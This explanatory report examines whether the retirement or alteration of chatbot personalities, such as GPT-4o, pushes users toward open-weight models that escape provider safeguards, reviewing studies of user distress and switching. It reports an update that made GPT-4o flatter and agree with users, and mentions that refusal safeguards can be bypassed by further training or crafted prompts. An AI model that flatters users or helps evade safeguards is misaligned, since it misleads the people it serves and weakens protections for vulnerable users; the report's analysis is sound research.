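# Does demand for stable AI personalities push users to open-weight models, and what does that do to safety?

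## What is the claim, and what does one need to know to judge it?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce their own. The companies that run these models and control access to them, called providers, often update and replace them. Someone who uses a chatbot to check spreadsheets will mostly care whether the new model works better, but someone who talks to it every evening may lose a familiar personality, meaning the tone, warmth, habits and refusals by which users recognise a model. Some users have built up a companion, a character with whom they have a continuing relationship, and that character may not survive an update. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite protests from some of its users.

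GPT-4o is a closed model: people can use it only through its provider's app or interface. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and no company can alter or take back the downloaded copy. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, open weights give users "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate", but they also rule out many of the measures companies use to detect misuse, control access or withdraw a model. This raises the worry that people who want a stable personality will move to open-weight models, where the companies' safeguards will no longer apply.

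Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. A provider changes a model's behaviour without the user's consent (a provider-imposed change).
2. Some users value the old behaviour enough to leave.
3. Some of those who leave choose an open-weight model.
4. Their use then escapes provider-side safeguards, the protections that work only while the provider runs the model, such as monitoring, account bans and the routing of people in crisis to help.

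The argument would be true if even one person did all this, but its importance depends on how many people do and who they are. The number is the users affected by a change, times the share who leave because of it, times the share of leavers who choose open-weight models, times the share of those whose use escapes the safeguards. As an invented example, if a change upsets 1,000,000 people, 5% of them leave over it, 10% of the leavers pick an open-weight model and 20% of those end up beyond any company's view, the result is 1,000 people. Doubling any one of the percentages doubles the result, so one bad estimate makes the total unreliable even if the other figures are good. Even 1,000 people could matter a good deal if they were mostly the people in distress for whom providers built the safeguards.

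### What would confirm or break each link

The easiest part to establish is that providers change their models. Release notes record many changes, and anyone who kept old answers can put the same questions to the new model and compare. Unannounced changes are harder to establish. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without announcing it in advance, because the company expected the difference to be fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that is, inclined to flatter and agree, and that the company began withdrawing it within days. Users can also perceive a change that didn't happen, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and a few cold replies may feel like an update. Complaints are therefore a reason to look for a change, and this part of the claim would fail for any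 wave of complaints that matched no actual change.

It is harder to find out whether people leave, because anger is much easier to observe than departure. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, uses Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between two responses to a worsening service, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Posts on social media are voice. Evidence of exit would be cancellations or falling use among the affected accounts, compared with the usual rate, and some sign that the lost personality was the reason. Providers hold most of those records. If the protesters kept their subscriptions, the link between losing a personality and leaving would be weak, though this would not prove that they cared little. Switching costs, meaning the money, time and value a user loses by moving to another service, can keep an unhappy user in place.

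The best evidence on whether users move to open-weight models for a stable personality would come from tracking the same people as they switch services and asking them why they chose the new one. The claim fails if nearly all of them go to a rival closed chatbot or stop using chatbots. Growth in the total use of open-weight models is poor evidence for or against this, because people may choose these models for being cheap, private or less prone to refuse. Such use could grow even if no provider ever changed a personality.

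The claim that users escape safeguards is true almost by definition for people who run a model at home, because a provider cannot monitor conversations that never reach its servers. It is less clear for people who use an open-weight model on another company's servers, because that company may do some monitoring of its own. Built-in safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests, are also part of the weights, although *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get around them through further training or cleverly worded prompts. To judge the harm, one would have to know how much the provider's safeguards were doing for these particular users before they left, since losing safeguards that did very little would do little harm.

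### Where a personality comes from

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training. They determine how the model turns input text into output text. The weights are stored as files. A copy on another machine works the same way as the original, and it doesn't change unless someone edits it or trains it further.

Training sets the values of a model's weights, which determine most of its character. OpenAI described this process in its account of the April 2025 episode. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts and the company scores the responses using several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether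 it is safe and whether users like it. The company then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's personality. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

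OpenAI also says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. So two users who both want "the old GPT-4o" back may have different versions in mind.

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Every chat in Anthropic's apps begins with one. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information, such as details of the company's products, and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic revises the prompt from time to time and publishes one version for each current model, but some chats, including those with web search turned on, use unpublished versions. An outsider who wanted to recreate the exact conditions of a beloved chat might therefore lack the system prompt it used.

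Memory is a store of notes about the user that the app draws on in later conversations. It changes the text the model works from but leaves the weights the same. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which users explicitly ask ChatGPT to keep, from information the app picks up from past chats. For a companion, this store can matter as much as tone of voice, since it may hold the names, running jokes and shared history. Providers redesign memory too. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced saved memories in April 2024. A year later it added a background process that compiles notes from past conversations, and in 2026 it began moving users to a new memory system built on that process.

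All three parts sit on the provider's servers, so the provider can change them overnight. New weights take a long time to prepare, but the provider can release them to every user quickly. OpenAI began rolling out the April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. Late on Sunday, it rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. In five days, ChatGPT users had used at least three configurations under the same name.

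A provider can also leave the weights, prompt and memory unchanged but send a message to a different model from the one the user chose. Doing this automatically with sensitive messages is called safety routing. As Wu records, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the app could do this mid-conversation.

### The ladder of control

There are two arrangements between an ordinary chatbot app and a model run on one's own computer. With each step from the app toward the local model, the original provider has less control and the user has more work.

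| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can see the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed app | The provider, at any time | The provider |
| Closed model through a developer interface, in a dated version | The provider undertakes to keep the version fixed, but can retire it | The provider, with some exceptions for approved customers |
| Hosted open-weight use | The host, on its own servers | The host and any intermediary |
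| Self-hosting | The user | The user |

A developer interface, or API, is a paid channel through which software sends text to a model and gets text back. The app's system prompt does not apply there, so users write their own. OpenAI offers snapshots, fixed versions that let a customer "lock in" a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. Other model names are pointers, and the model they lead to can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 describes "chat-latest" as leading to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have, with regular updates. GPT-4o had a similar pointer, "chatgpt-4o-latest". Wu found that by August 2026 OpenAI had issued no dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o, and that the newest fixed version still dated from November 2024.

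A fixed version is also available only for a limited time. Under OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers get at least six months' notice before a generally available model is retired, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, including the chat versions. Safety or legal concerns can shorten both periods.

The provider can still look at what passes through the interface. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers can get an exemption if OpenAI approves it. Terms differ between companies and are changing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data.

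Hosted open-weight use means using an open-weight model on someone else's servers, through an app or a paid interface. The host decides which version of the model to run, when to stop running it, and, if it offers an app, what system prompt to add. It cannot take the weights out of circulation, so a user whose host drops a model can look for another host with the same files. Privacy depends on the host. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, tells users that each host has its own policy on logging and retention. Messages sent this way go through OpenRouter as well as the host.

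Self-hosting means running the weights on one's own computer or on a rented machine that one controls. The user keeps the system prompt and memory as files, and nothing changes unless the user changes it. A rented machine is slightly less private because someone else owns the hardware.

An invented user, Ana, illustrates how someone could move in steps from ChatGPT to an open-weight model at home. In January 2026 she talks most evenings to a companion she has built on GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On February 13 the model disappears from the app. She signs up for the developer interface and picks "chatgpt-4o-latest" because the name sounds right, but OpenAI shuts it down four days later. The dated version from November 2024 is still available, so she writes a system prompt for it from her old chats. This version predates the updates she was used to, and its voice is slightly off. It will eventually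 be retired too, so she turns to porting, which means recreating a companion on another model from prompts, saved memories or past conversations. She chooses an open-weight model on a host's servers. When the host drops that model in the autumn, she downloads the same weights and runs them on a computer at home.

Ana used an open-weight model on both of her last two steps, but self-hosted only on the last. The difference matters because most available statistics measure open-weight adoption of any kind. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), for example, classes a model as open source if its weights are publicly available, and counts the traffic that passes through OpenRouter. Such a count would include Ana while a company was still handling all her messages, but would lose her once she moved the model to her own computer, where no company could see her use it. Download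 counts would include her, but also every firm that downloads the files to host them and everyone who tries the model once and deletes it.

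## How do providers change a model's behaviour, and how do users react?

Replika, an app that gives each user a customisable companion, removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decision to regulatory and legal pressure. Users could still talk to their companions but called them "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Some months later, another companion app, Soulmate, shut down about a week after announcing its closure, and its users held digital funerals.

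In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that upset users, and soon withdrew it. According to Do and colleagues, the company acknowledged that changing a model's default personality could be unsettling or distressing.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company presented the switch as an upgrade. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, some from people whose work routines had been disrupted and others from people who were grieving. On August 10, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that suddenly withdrawing models that users depended on in their workflows had been a mistake. Anthropic saw a smaller reaction that month, after it had shut off three Claude 3 models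 with about two months' notice. On August 2, about 200 people held a funeral for the models in a San Francisco warehouse.

Most of the changes that autumn were restrictions. By September, ChatGPT's safety routing was sending some conversations, especially those that showed emotional distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some users complained that this interrupted conversations with the model they had chosen. Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, was under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. It had introduced a version for teenagers with limits on romantic and mature content. In October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, and it capped their use at two hours a day until then. The same month, OpenAI said it would allow mature content for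 adults who verified their age, but it had dropped the plan by March 2026 (Lee, Bo and colleagues, *Large Language Lovers*, 2026).

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. It said that its newer models had the improvements to personality and creative work that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Researchers have studied the sudden removal in August 2025 far more closely than this one.

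### What providers change, and why

To find out how typical these cases are, Do and colleagues searched the news and company announcements for changes to 79 chatbot and companion apps, each with at least a million downloads. They searched separately for services that had already closed. They identified 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Sixteen of the platforms were built for companionship or emotional support, and the other three were ChatGPT, Meta AI and Inflection's Pi. They counted a change only if users lost access altogether or if they found a record of users objecting to it.

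They sorted the events into six types:

| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A service, character or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate closed |
| Users could talk less, or keep less of their history | 7 | Chai, as an experiment, showed only the last 14 days of chats |
| Rules narrowed what users could say or receive | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to a different model |
| The underlying model changed | 4 | Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2 |
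| One way of reaching the service disappeared | 2 | SpicyChat lost its iPhone app |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play |

Only four of the 30 cases were changes to the model behind a companion that otherwise stayed in place. One was Character.AI's PipSqueak 2, which users complained had made familiar characters repetitive, less conversational and inconsistent with how they had behaved before. Withdrawing a model can have the same effect, as it did for GPT-4o's users, but eight of the 11 disappearances were closures of whole services.

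Safety or regulation was the most common reason for a change, accounting for 15 events. Commercial or organisational trouble accounted for 11 and product development for five, with one event counted twice because it had two reasons. The safety category is broad. It includes Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims and some changes that app stores' policies forced on companion apps. Still, all five cases in which providers narrowed their conversation rules fall into this category, whereas three of the four model changes came from product development. Users who leave because of a new safety rule are therefore leaving because of the kind of protection that open-weight models may lack.

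The list over-represents changes that caused a visible protest, so it can't show how often providers make each kind of change, or how often they make one that nobody minds.

### Three different complaints

People who protest against an update may be objecting to a changed personality, tighter content rules, or the loss of a choice. Character.AI's users could complain about PipSqueak 2 even if every rule had stayed the same. Replika's users lost a kind of conversation when the company stopped allowing it. In August 2025, a ChatGPT subscriber could like GPT-5 and still resent being unable to choose another model.

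Each complaint has a different remedy. Someone who misses the old personality needs the old weights, or something very close to them. Someone who objects to the content rules needs a model that stays permissive, even if it changes every month in other ways. Someone who resents the lost choice may be satisfied once the provider offers the old model again. Only the first person is strictly asking for stability, so counting everyone who was angry about an update will overstate the demand for it.

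Complaints about rules, personality and choice of model are hard to separate, because one change can provoke all of them. Safety routing, for example, enforces a rule by sending the user's message to a different model, which replaces the personality and overrides the user's choice.

The most detailed attempt to separate users' practical dependence on a model from their attachment to it is a study of the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from X, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled its themes. About 13% of the posts mentioned dependence on GPT-4o for work and other practical tasks, 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% did both. Creative professionals wrote of losing a business partner, while others wrote of losing a friend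 without a chance to say goodbye. Nearly three in five posts matched none of the ten themes on the researchers' list. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, so a few frequent posters may have had a large effect on the percentages.

Lai then tested whether the loss of choice had contributed to the protest, using word lists to find posts that described a loss of choice and to grade their wording from 0 (none) to 3 (words such as "forced" or "imposed"). Other lists identified two styles of protest, one about rights and consent and the other about grief and betrayal. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the rest, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Language of grief and betrayal appeared in 19.3% and 13.4% respectively, a gap that could be due to chance. The link with rights language came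 almost entirely from the posts with the harshest wording. Rights language appeared in about 15% of posts graded 0 to 2, but in 51.6% of the 31 posts graded 3.

Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped to turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. That is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. A person who writes that a change was "forced" on them is already close to talking about consent, so the two measures overlap in meaning even though the word lists share no terms. Everyone in the sample was using the campaign's hashtag, so Lai can't compare them with people who lost the same choice and didn't protest. The return of GPT-4o could have been a better test, because anger about choice should fade once the choice is back, but Lai's data stop only a few days after Altman promised to bring it back.

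Among people with romantic AI companions, tighter rules seem to have caused more discussion than changes in the model's character. Lee and colleagues studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members, and used software to sort 2,000 of its threads by topic. Of these, 283 were reactions to model changes and limitations. Adding up the topics within that group gives 187 threads about refusals, safety rules and rerouting, 62 about changes in how companions responded, and 34 about Altman and OpenAI's policies. The sorting was rough, agreeing with human labels on 78% of a sample of 50 threads. A thread about rerouting may well be about a lost personality too. The data also come from October to December 2025, when rerouting was new.

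Users were already discussing platform rules and technical problems before rerouting began. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts, written between 2017 and August 2025, in which people described their own romances with AI. Over those years, the discussion shifted from happy intimacy toward the platforms' rules, technical problems and consequences in the users' lives.

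### How much distress follows a change

Do and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to measure the harm. Of their 30 events, 19 had a clear starting date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums about the affected platforms, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They used programs trained on Reddit forums about depression, anxiety, stress, suicide and loneliness to mark posts with similar language, then tracked the daily share of marked posts. For grief, they used a word list that scored how positive and how emotionally intense the language was.

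Their method, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before an event and checks whether the later figures depart from it. Simplified, the model for one event is:

expected level on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cx* + *D*(*j* + *st*)

Here *t* counts days from the event, *a* is the usual level and *b* is the earlier trend. The term *x* is the same measure in three forums that the event should not have affected (on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant), and *c* is how closely the two measures move together. *D* is 0 before the event and 1 from that day on, so *j* is the immediate jump and *s* is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The researchers fitted all 19 events together, estimating a separate jump for each but pulling the estimates toward a common average so that one noisy forum would not distort the result.

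After the event, the odds of a post containing suicidal expression jumped by an average of 11.5% (0.1092 in log odds). As an invented example, if 100 posts in every 10,000 had contained it before, about 111 would contain it afterwards. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress, and grief language became more intense. There was no clear average jump in loneliness or depression. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for suicidal expression runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, and the one for anxiety runs from almost no rise to 21%. After the initial jump, stress began to ease by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend.

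The immediate effects were worse when a change removed or severely restricted something that users' relationship with the AI relied on. The researchers judged that 22 of the 30 changes did this, before measuring any effects. For these changes, the change in odds was larger by a factor of 1.46 for suicidal expression and 1.35 for loneliness. Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, also seemed to matter. Where the provider offered none, the change in odds for loneliness was larger by a factor of 1.49. Poor communication made no clear difference on the day, but depressive language grew faster afterwards. The researchers did not detect a difference for changes that affected children or other vulnerable groups, but they had few such cases to compare.

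By this standard, the removal of GPT-4o was severe and the flattery update of April 2025 was mild, because the model and all its functions stayed in place. Three of the four model changes on the list counted as mild. The evidence of distress is therefore strongest for losses and restrictions. It is much weaker for shifts in tone, the change that people who want a stable personality would most obviously want to avoid.

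All these figures describe posts, and are uncertain evidence of how people feel. A forum's posts can become more negative because its members feel worse, but also because distressed members post more while contented ones stay quiet. The programs were trained on people's writing about their own lives and may be inaccurate on posts mourning a chatbot's "death". Members of these forums are probably more devoted to their companions than most users are, and the researchers mostly chose events already known to have caused complaints. Other events may have coincided with a change, and some changes had no exact starting date because the provider rolled them out gradually. Do and colleagues treat the results as changes in what communities express and make no claim about anyone's clinical condition.

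Two weeks is also too short to show whether a community recovers. Lee and colleagues followed r/MyBoyfriendIsAI for longer, using 41,867 posts and comments to compare trends before and after the release of GPT-5. They scored the language people used for positivity and for how much control it conveyed. Neither score dropped much on the day of the release, but both trends reversed. The positivity score, which runs from 0 to 1, had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day. At that rate it would lose about 0.03 in 100 days. People also shared fewer pictures and creative prompts and talked more about platform updates.

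A slow decline like this is hard to attribute to GPT-5 alone, because safety routing began within weeks of the release. The researchers compared the forum only with its own past. They also sampled its highest-scoring and newest posts, so ordinary posts probably made up more of the sample toward the end of the period, which alone could have made the mood appear to worsen.

### Users who preferred the newer model

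Some people with AI companions welcomed the change. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, one respondent found GPT-5 less overblown and "far better" for it, and another praised a companion who was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The behaviour that some users missed as warmth had struck others as flattery. The survey had only 43 usable responses, so it shows that such users exist but not how many there are.

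A much larger comparison suggests that users don't always react with hostility to a new model. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025 and measured sentiment before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release. After Anthropic's Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points and the positive share rose by 5.3. Sentiment towards OpenAI partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mostly because complaints about lost features and forced upgrades declined and less because users were enthusiastic about the new model.

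These averages combine people who want very different things from a model. Claude 4's warm reception came largely from programmers, who had just gained general access to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The same release began the phase-out of the Claude 3 models that people mourned in San Francisco that August, but a few hundred mourners would hardly affect the averages. Anger after a release may also have little to do with personality. After GPT-5, many users complained about broken writing and coding routines. R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the worst reception. Negative posts rose by 16 points, mainly because heavy demand kept making DeepSeek's service fail, though some users also objected to censorship of political topics.

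### What users think has happened to the companion

Two users can come to opposite conclusions about the same update. Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums on chatbots and AI companions to learn how users explain the loss of a companion. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company and the software that ran it. Users' reactions depended on whom they blamed, whether they thought the loss was permanent, and how far they saw the companion as a person.

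Users who blamed the platform often believed the companion was intact but trapped, for example behind a safety filter. They repeatedly tried to bring it back by loading old conversations into new chats or looking for ways around the restrictions. One described this as an addiction to a painful cycle that always ended with the companion dying again. Users who thought the companion itself had changed for good tended to look back and grieve. Those who had ended the relationship found it easier to move on, even when the decision hurt. Users' wording didn't reliably show which group they belonged to. "Death" sometimes meant a final loss, but one user who spoke of it had partly "reincarnated" the companion on Google's Gemini. The researchers selected posts to find as many different patterns as possible, so the study can't show how common each one is.

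The #Keep4o campaigners seem to have thought about their companions differently. Lai quotes one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To that user, Rui was inseparable from GPT-4o. Lai suggests that this belief helps to explain why few posts in the campaign described moving to another service. The setting may also have contributed, because people demanding a model's return have little reason to say they have found a substitute, whereas users go to companion forums for advice on repairs.

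A user's belief about whether a companion can survive a change of model affects whether an open-weight model would help them. Only GPT-4o's own weights, which OpenAI has kept closed, can satisfy someone who thinks as Rui's user did. Users who believe the companion can survive the change have a reason to try another service, but that service could just as easily run a closed model.

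## Where do dissatisfied users go?

Most of the dissatisfied users researchers have traced either stayed with their provider or moved to another closed chatbot. A few went to open-weight models. The evidence is thin because outsiders cannot track accounts across services. Researchers have relied on forum posts, a survey of GPT-4o campaigners, a poll of technology enthusiasts and some interviews. Most of this work predates GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026 and mainly covers reactions to the first removal in August 2025 and the safety routing that followed.

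### Staying

Few #Keep4o campaigners wrote about leaving, as Lai also found in a smaller sample. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. Only 1,331 posts (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives, which included other services, the developer interface and older versions. Alternatives came up more often in arguments for keeping GPT-4o, and 28% of the posts that gave a reason said nothing else could adequately replace it. Some of those users may have tried other models and come back, and others may never have looked. Wu has checked the reliability of the reason labels but not yet the topic labels. People who had settled into an alternative probably also posted less.

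Some dissatisfied users paid to stay with their provider. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay to get a companion back. In a case like that, the provider gains revenue from a user it has upset.

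Software developers also tend to stay with their provider, though they have much less reason to mourn a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code edits that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the 2,236 edits that named a replacement, between 68% and 74% of developers stayed with the provider that had retired their model. Another 16% added a second provider, and only 8% switched. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch than the rest. For most of them, though, the successor model did the job, whereas GPT-4o's admirers objected to the successor itself. Kim's figures show how strongly developers favor their existing provider, but they don't measure how many people with AI companions leave theirs.

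### Why some people left ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on people who left comes from *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025), by two members of the #Keep4o campaign. In December 2025, they advertised a questionnaire under the campaign's hashtag and on a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and kept 645 responses after screening. Both researchers use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, and they wrote the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. They declare this conflict of interest and have published their questions and code. The survey cannot show what share of ordinary users left, because they recruited volunteers from online spaces where people gather to protest.

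About 125 respondents had left ChatGPT (124 to 129 answered each question). Of the 129 who answered about routing, 103 called it their main reason for leaving and another 22 said it had contributed. Among leavers, 92% cited overly restrictive guardrails as a reason. Paying subscribers could still select GPT-4o at the time, so they left mostly because of safety measures. Personality may also have mattered to them, because routing changes the model's voice as well as enforcing a rule.

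Fewer left because they had found something better. Duchesne and Xu put the share at 34.7%, but their breakdown implies about 43%, with 34.0% of the 47 leavers who had mainly used GPT-4o for accessibility and 48.7% of the other 78 giving this reason. On either figure, most leavers did not count a better alternative among their reasons.

The leavers also seem to have relied on GPT-4o more heavily than those who stayed. Three-quarters of leavers rated its help with a disability or health condition as significant or essential, compared with 59% of current users. Part of this gap arises because the two groups were asked the question in different ways. If some of the gap is real, a count of leavers would understate what is at stake, because those who relied on the model most would be the ones leaving.

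Duchesne and Xu do not report where the users who left went, but they do report which alternatives current users with a disability or health condition had tried for their accessibility needs. These included Gemini, Grok, Claude and OpenAI's own GPT-5 models. Of the 244 who answered, 90% had looked for a replacement, and 94.5% of those said they had found nothing adequate. That failure rate was bound to be high, because the group excluded anyone who had found a good replacement and left.

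### Another closed chatbot

When OpenAI announced the final retirement, people with AI partners began advising each other on where to move, and PC Gamer (2026) found that they usually recommended Claude. *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, one of the guides users wrote for each other, describes how Rob (SuddenFrosting951) moved his companion, Lani, out of ChatGPT. He compared services on features such as memory, voice and how much text the model could take in at once. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, misread Lani's files and mistook the couple's dog for a cat. Grok invented details of their history. Rob settled on Claude, although at first it often refused to play Lani and answered that it was Claude.

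DeepSeek's own service also failed his test, because it kept rejecting Lani's history files as sensitive content. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so another host, or Rob's own computer, might have run one without that filter. He does not discuss self-hosting. He moved Lani to Claude, whose provider also retires models, as the mourners in San Francisco had found out in 2025. The move therefore did not protect Lani from another change imposed by a provider.

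Interviews by Lee and colleagues in late 2025 suggest the same. They spoke to 13 people with AI companions, some of whom had volunteered after a survey and some of whom posted about their companions on TikTok. The researchers list six who had moved a companion out of ChatGPT. Two moved to Grok, one each to Claude, Gemini and Le Chat, and one to a model running locally. One of the Grok users found that the companion said all the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". Disruptions rarely ended the relationships, and people tried many ways to restore a companion, both inside and outside ChatGPT.

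Among technology enthusiasts, too, most recorded switches led from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums on AI and productivity, and based their figures on switching on 237 responses. They asked whether people had changed their main chatbot, and from which one:

| New main chatbot | People who switched to it | Of these, from ChatGPT |
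|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21 | 18 |
| Claude | 14 | 11 |
| Mistral | 8 | 6 |
| Grok | 6 | 5 |

Half of those who switched to DeepSeek also came from ChatGPT. This pattern is weak evidence of discontent with ChatGPT in particular, because ChatGPT had the most users and 72% of them had started with it. The figures also don't show how many people switched because a model's personality had changed. But Grok's users gave its content policy as their strongest reason for choosing it, which fits the complaints about guardrails among people who left ChatGPT.

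The same survey shows why "leaving" is hard to define. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, only 17.6% used a single chatbot, and more than half used at least three. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported data from the app-analytics company Apptopia showing that only one in five AI users used several apps. The two figures come from different methods, but the gap suggests that the enthusiasts in the survey are unusual. Someone who already uses three chatbots can move their evening conversations to Claude and keep ChatGPT for work. OpenAI would see less use but no cancellation, and a researcher counting departures would miss the move.

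### GPT-4o through the developer interface

Users who wanted GPT-4o itself could still reach it for a while through OpenAI's developer interface. AI companies often remove a model from an app but keep it available there. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* calls this the kind of retirement most people notice, and often "not a real death at all". The day after GPT-5 came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there might be a "small but determined rush" to chat services that other companies had built on OpenAI's interface.

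Such services appeared around the final retirement. One, gpt4oll, advertises GPT-4o through OpenAI's official interface, with saved conversations and file uploads. Another promised "GPT-4o resurrected", with a free tier, unlimited memory and a tool for importing old ChatGPT conversations. *Lazarus AI Chat* had three followers and no reviews four days after it went up on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new software. The launch drew little notice there, but followers on a launch site are a poor guide to the number of customers.

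These services can sell only the models OpenAI still supplies, so they also lost "chatgpt-4o-latest" within days of the retirement. According to OpenAI, customers on its business and education plans could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. A person who moves to a reseller leaves the ChatGPT app, but their messages still go to OpenAI, and the reseller can now read them too. These moves do not increase the number of people using open-weight models.

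### Companion apps

Dissatisfied users could move to apps built for companionship, but these apps start from a small base. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) includes a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were far more common for this (68%) than companionship apps (5%).

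Small companion apps have nevertheless sought out people whom larger platforms have banned or put off. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes sites, many of them run by one person, that attract these users as large platforms tighten their safety rules. The sites have weak age checks, and their developers can read private chats. The investigation establishes that this market exists but not how large it is. Users who move to these sites can lose a large provider's safeguards without downloading anything. Some of the apps may run open-weight models, in which case their customers are using hosted open-weight models without having chosen to.

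### Open-weight models

The best available figure for open-weight use among people with AI companions comes from Pataranutaporn and colleagues. They took the 1,506 top-ranked posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI from December 2024 to August 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4 answer 19 questions about each one, including which platforms it mentioned and whether its author had switched platforms. They report each platform as a share of all posts, many of which named no platform. The last column below converts their figures to shares of the 810 platform labels, since one post could receive several labels.

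| Platform | Share of all posts | Approximate share of platform labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.7% | 68% |
| Claude | 3.5% | 7% |
| Character.AI | 2.6% | 5% |
| Replika | 1.6% | 3% |
| Local or open-source models | 1.3% | 2% |

The open-weight share is about 20 posts. Platform switching appeared in 2.9% of posts, or about 44, and the researchers do not say where those people went. With numbers this small, a few wrong labels would change the result noticeably, and the labels are not very reliable. When the researchers repeated the labeling with another model, GPT-5-nano, the average overlap between the two models' labels was 0.506 on questions that allowed several answers, where 1 means identical labels and 0 means none in common.

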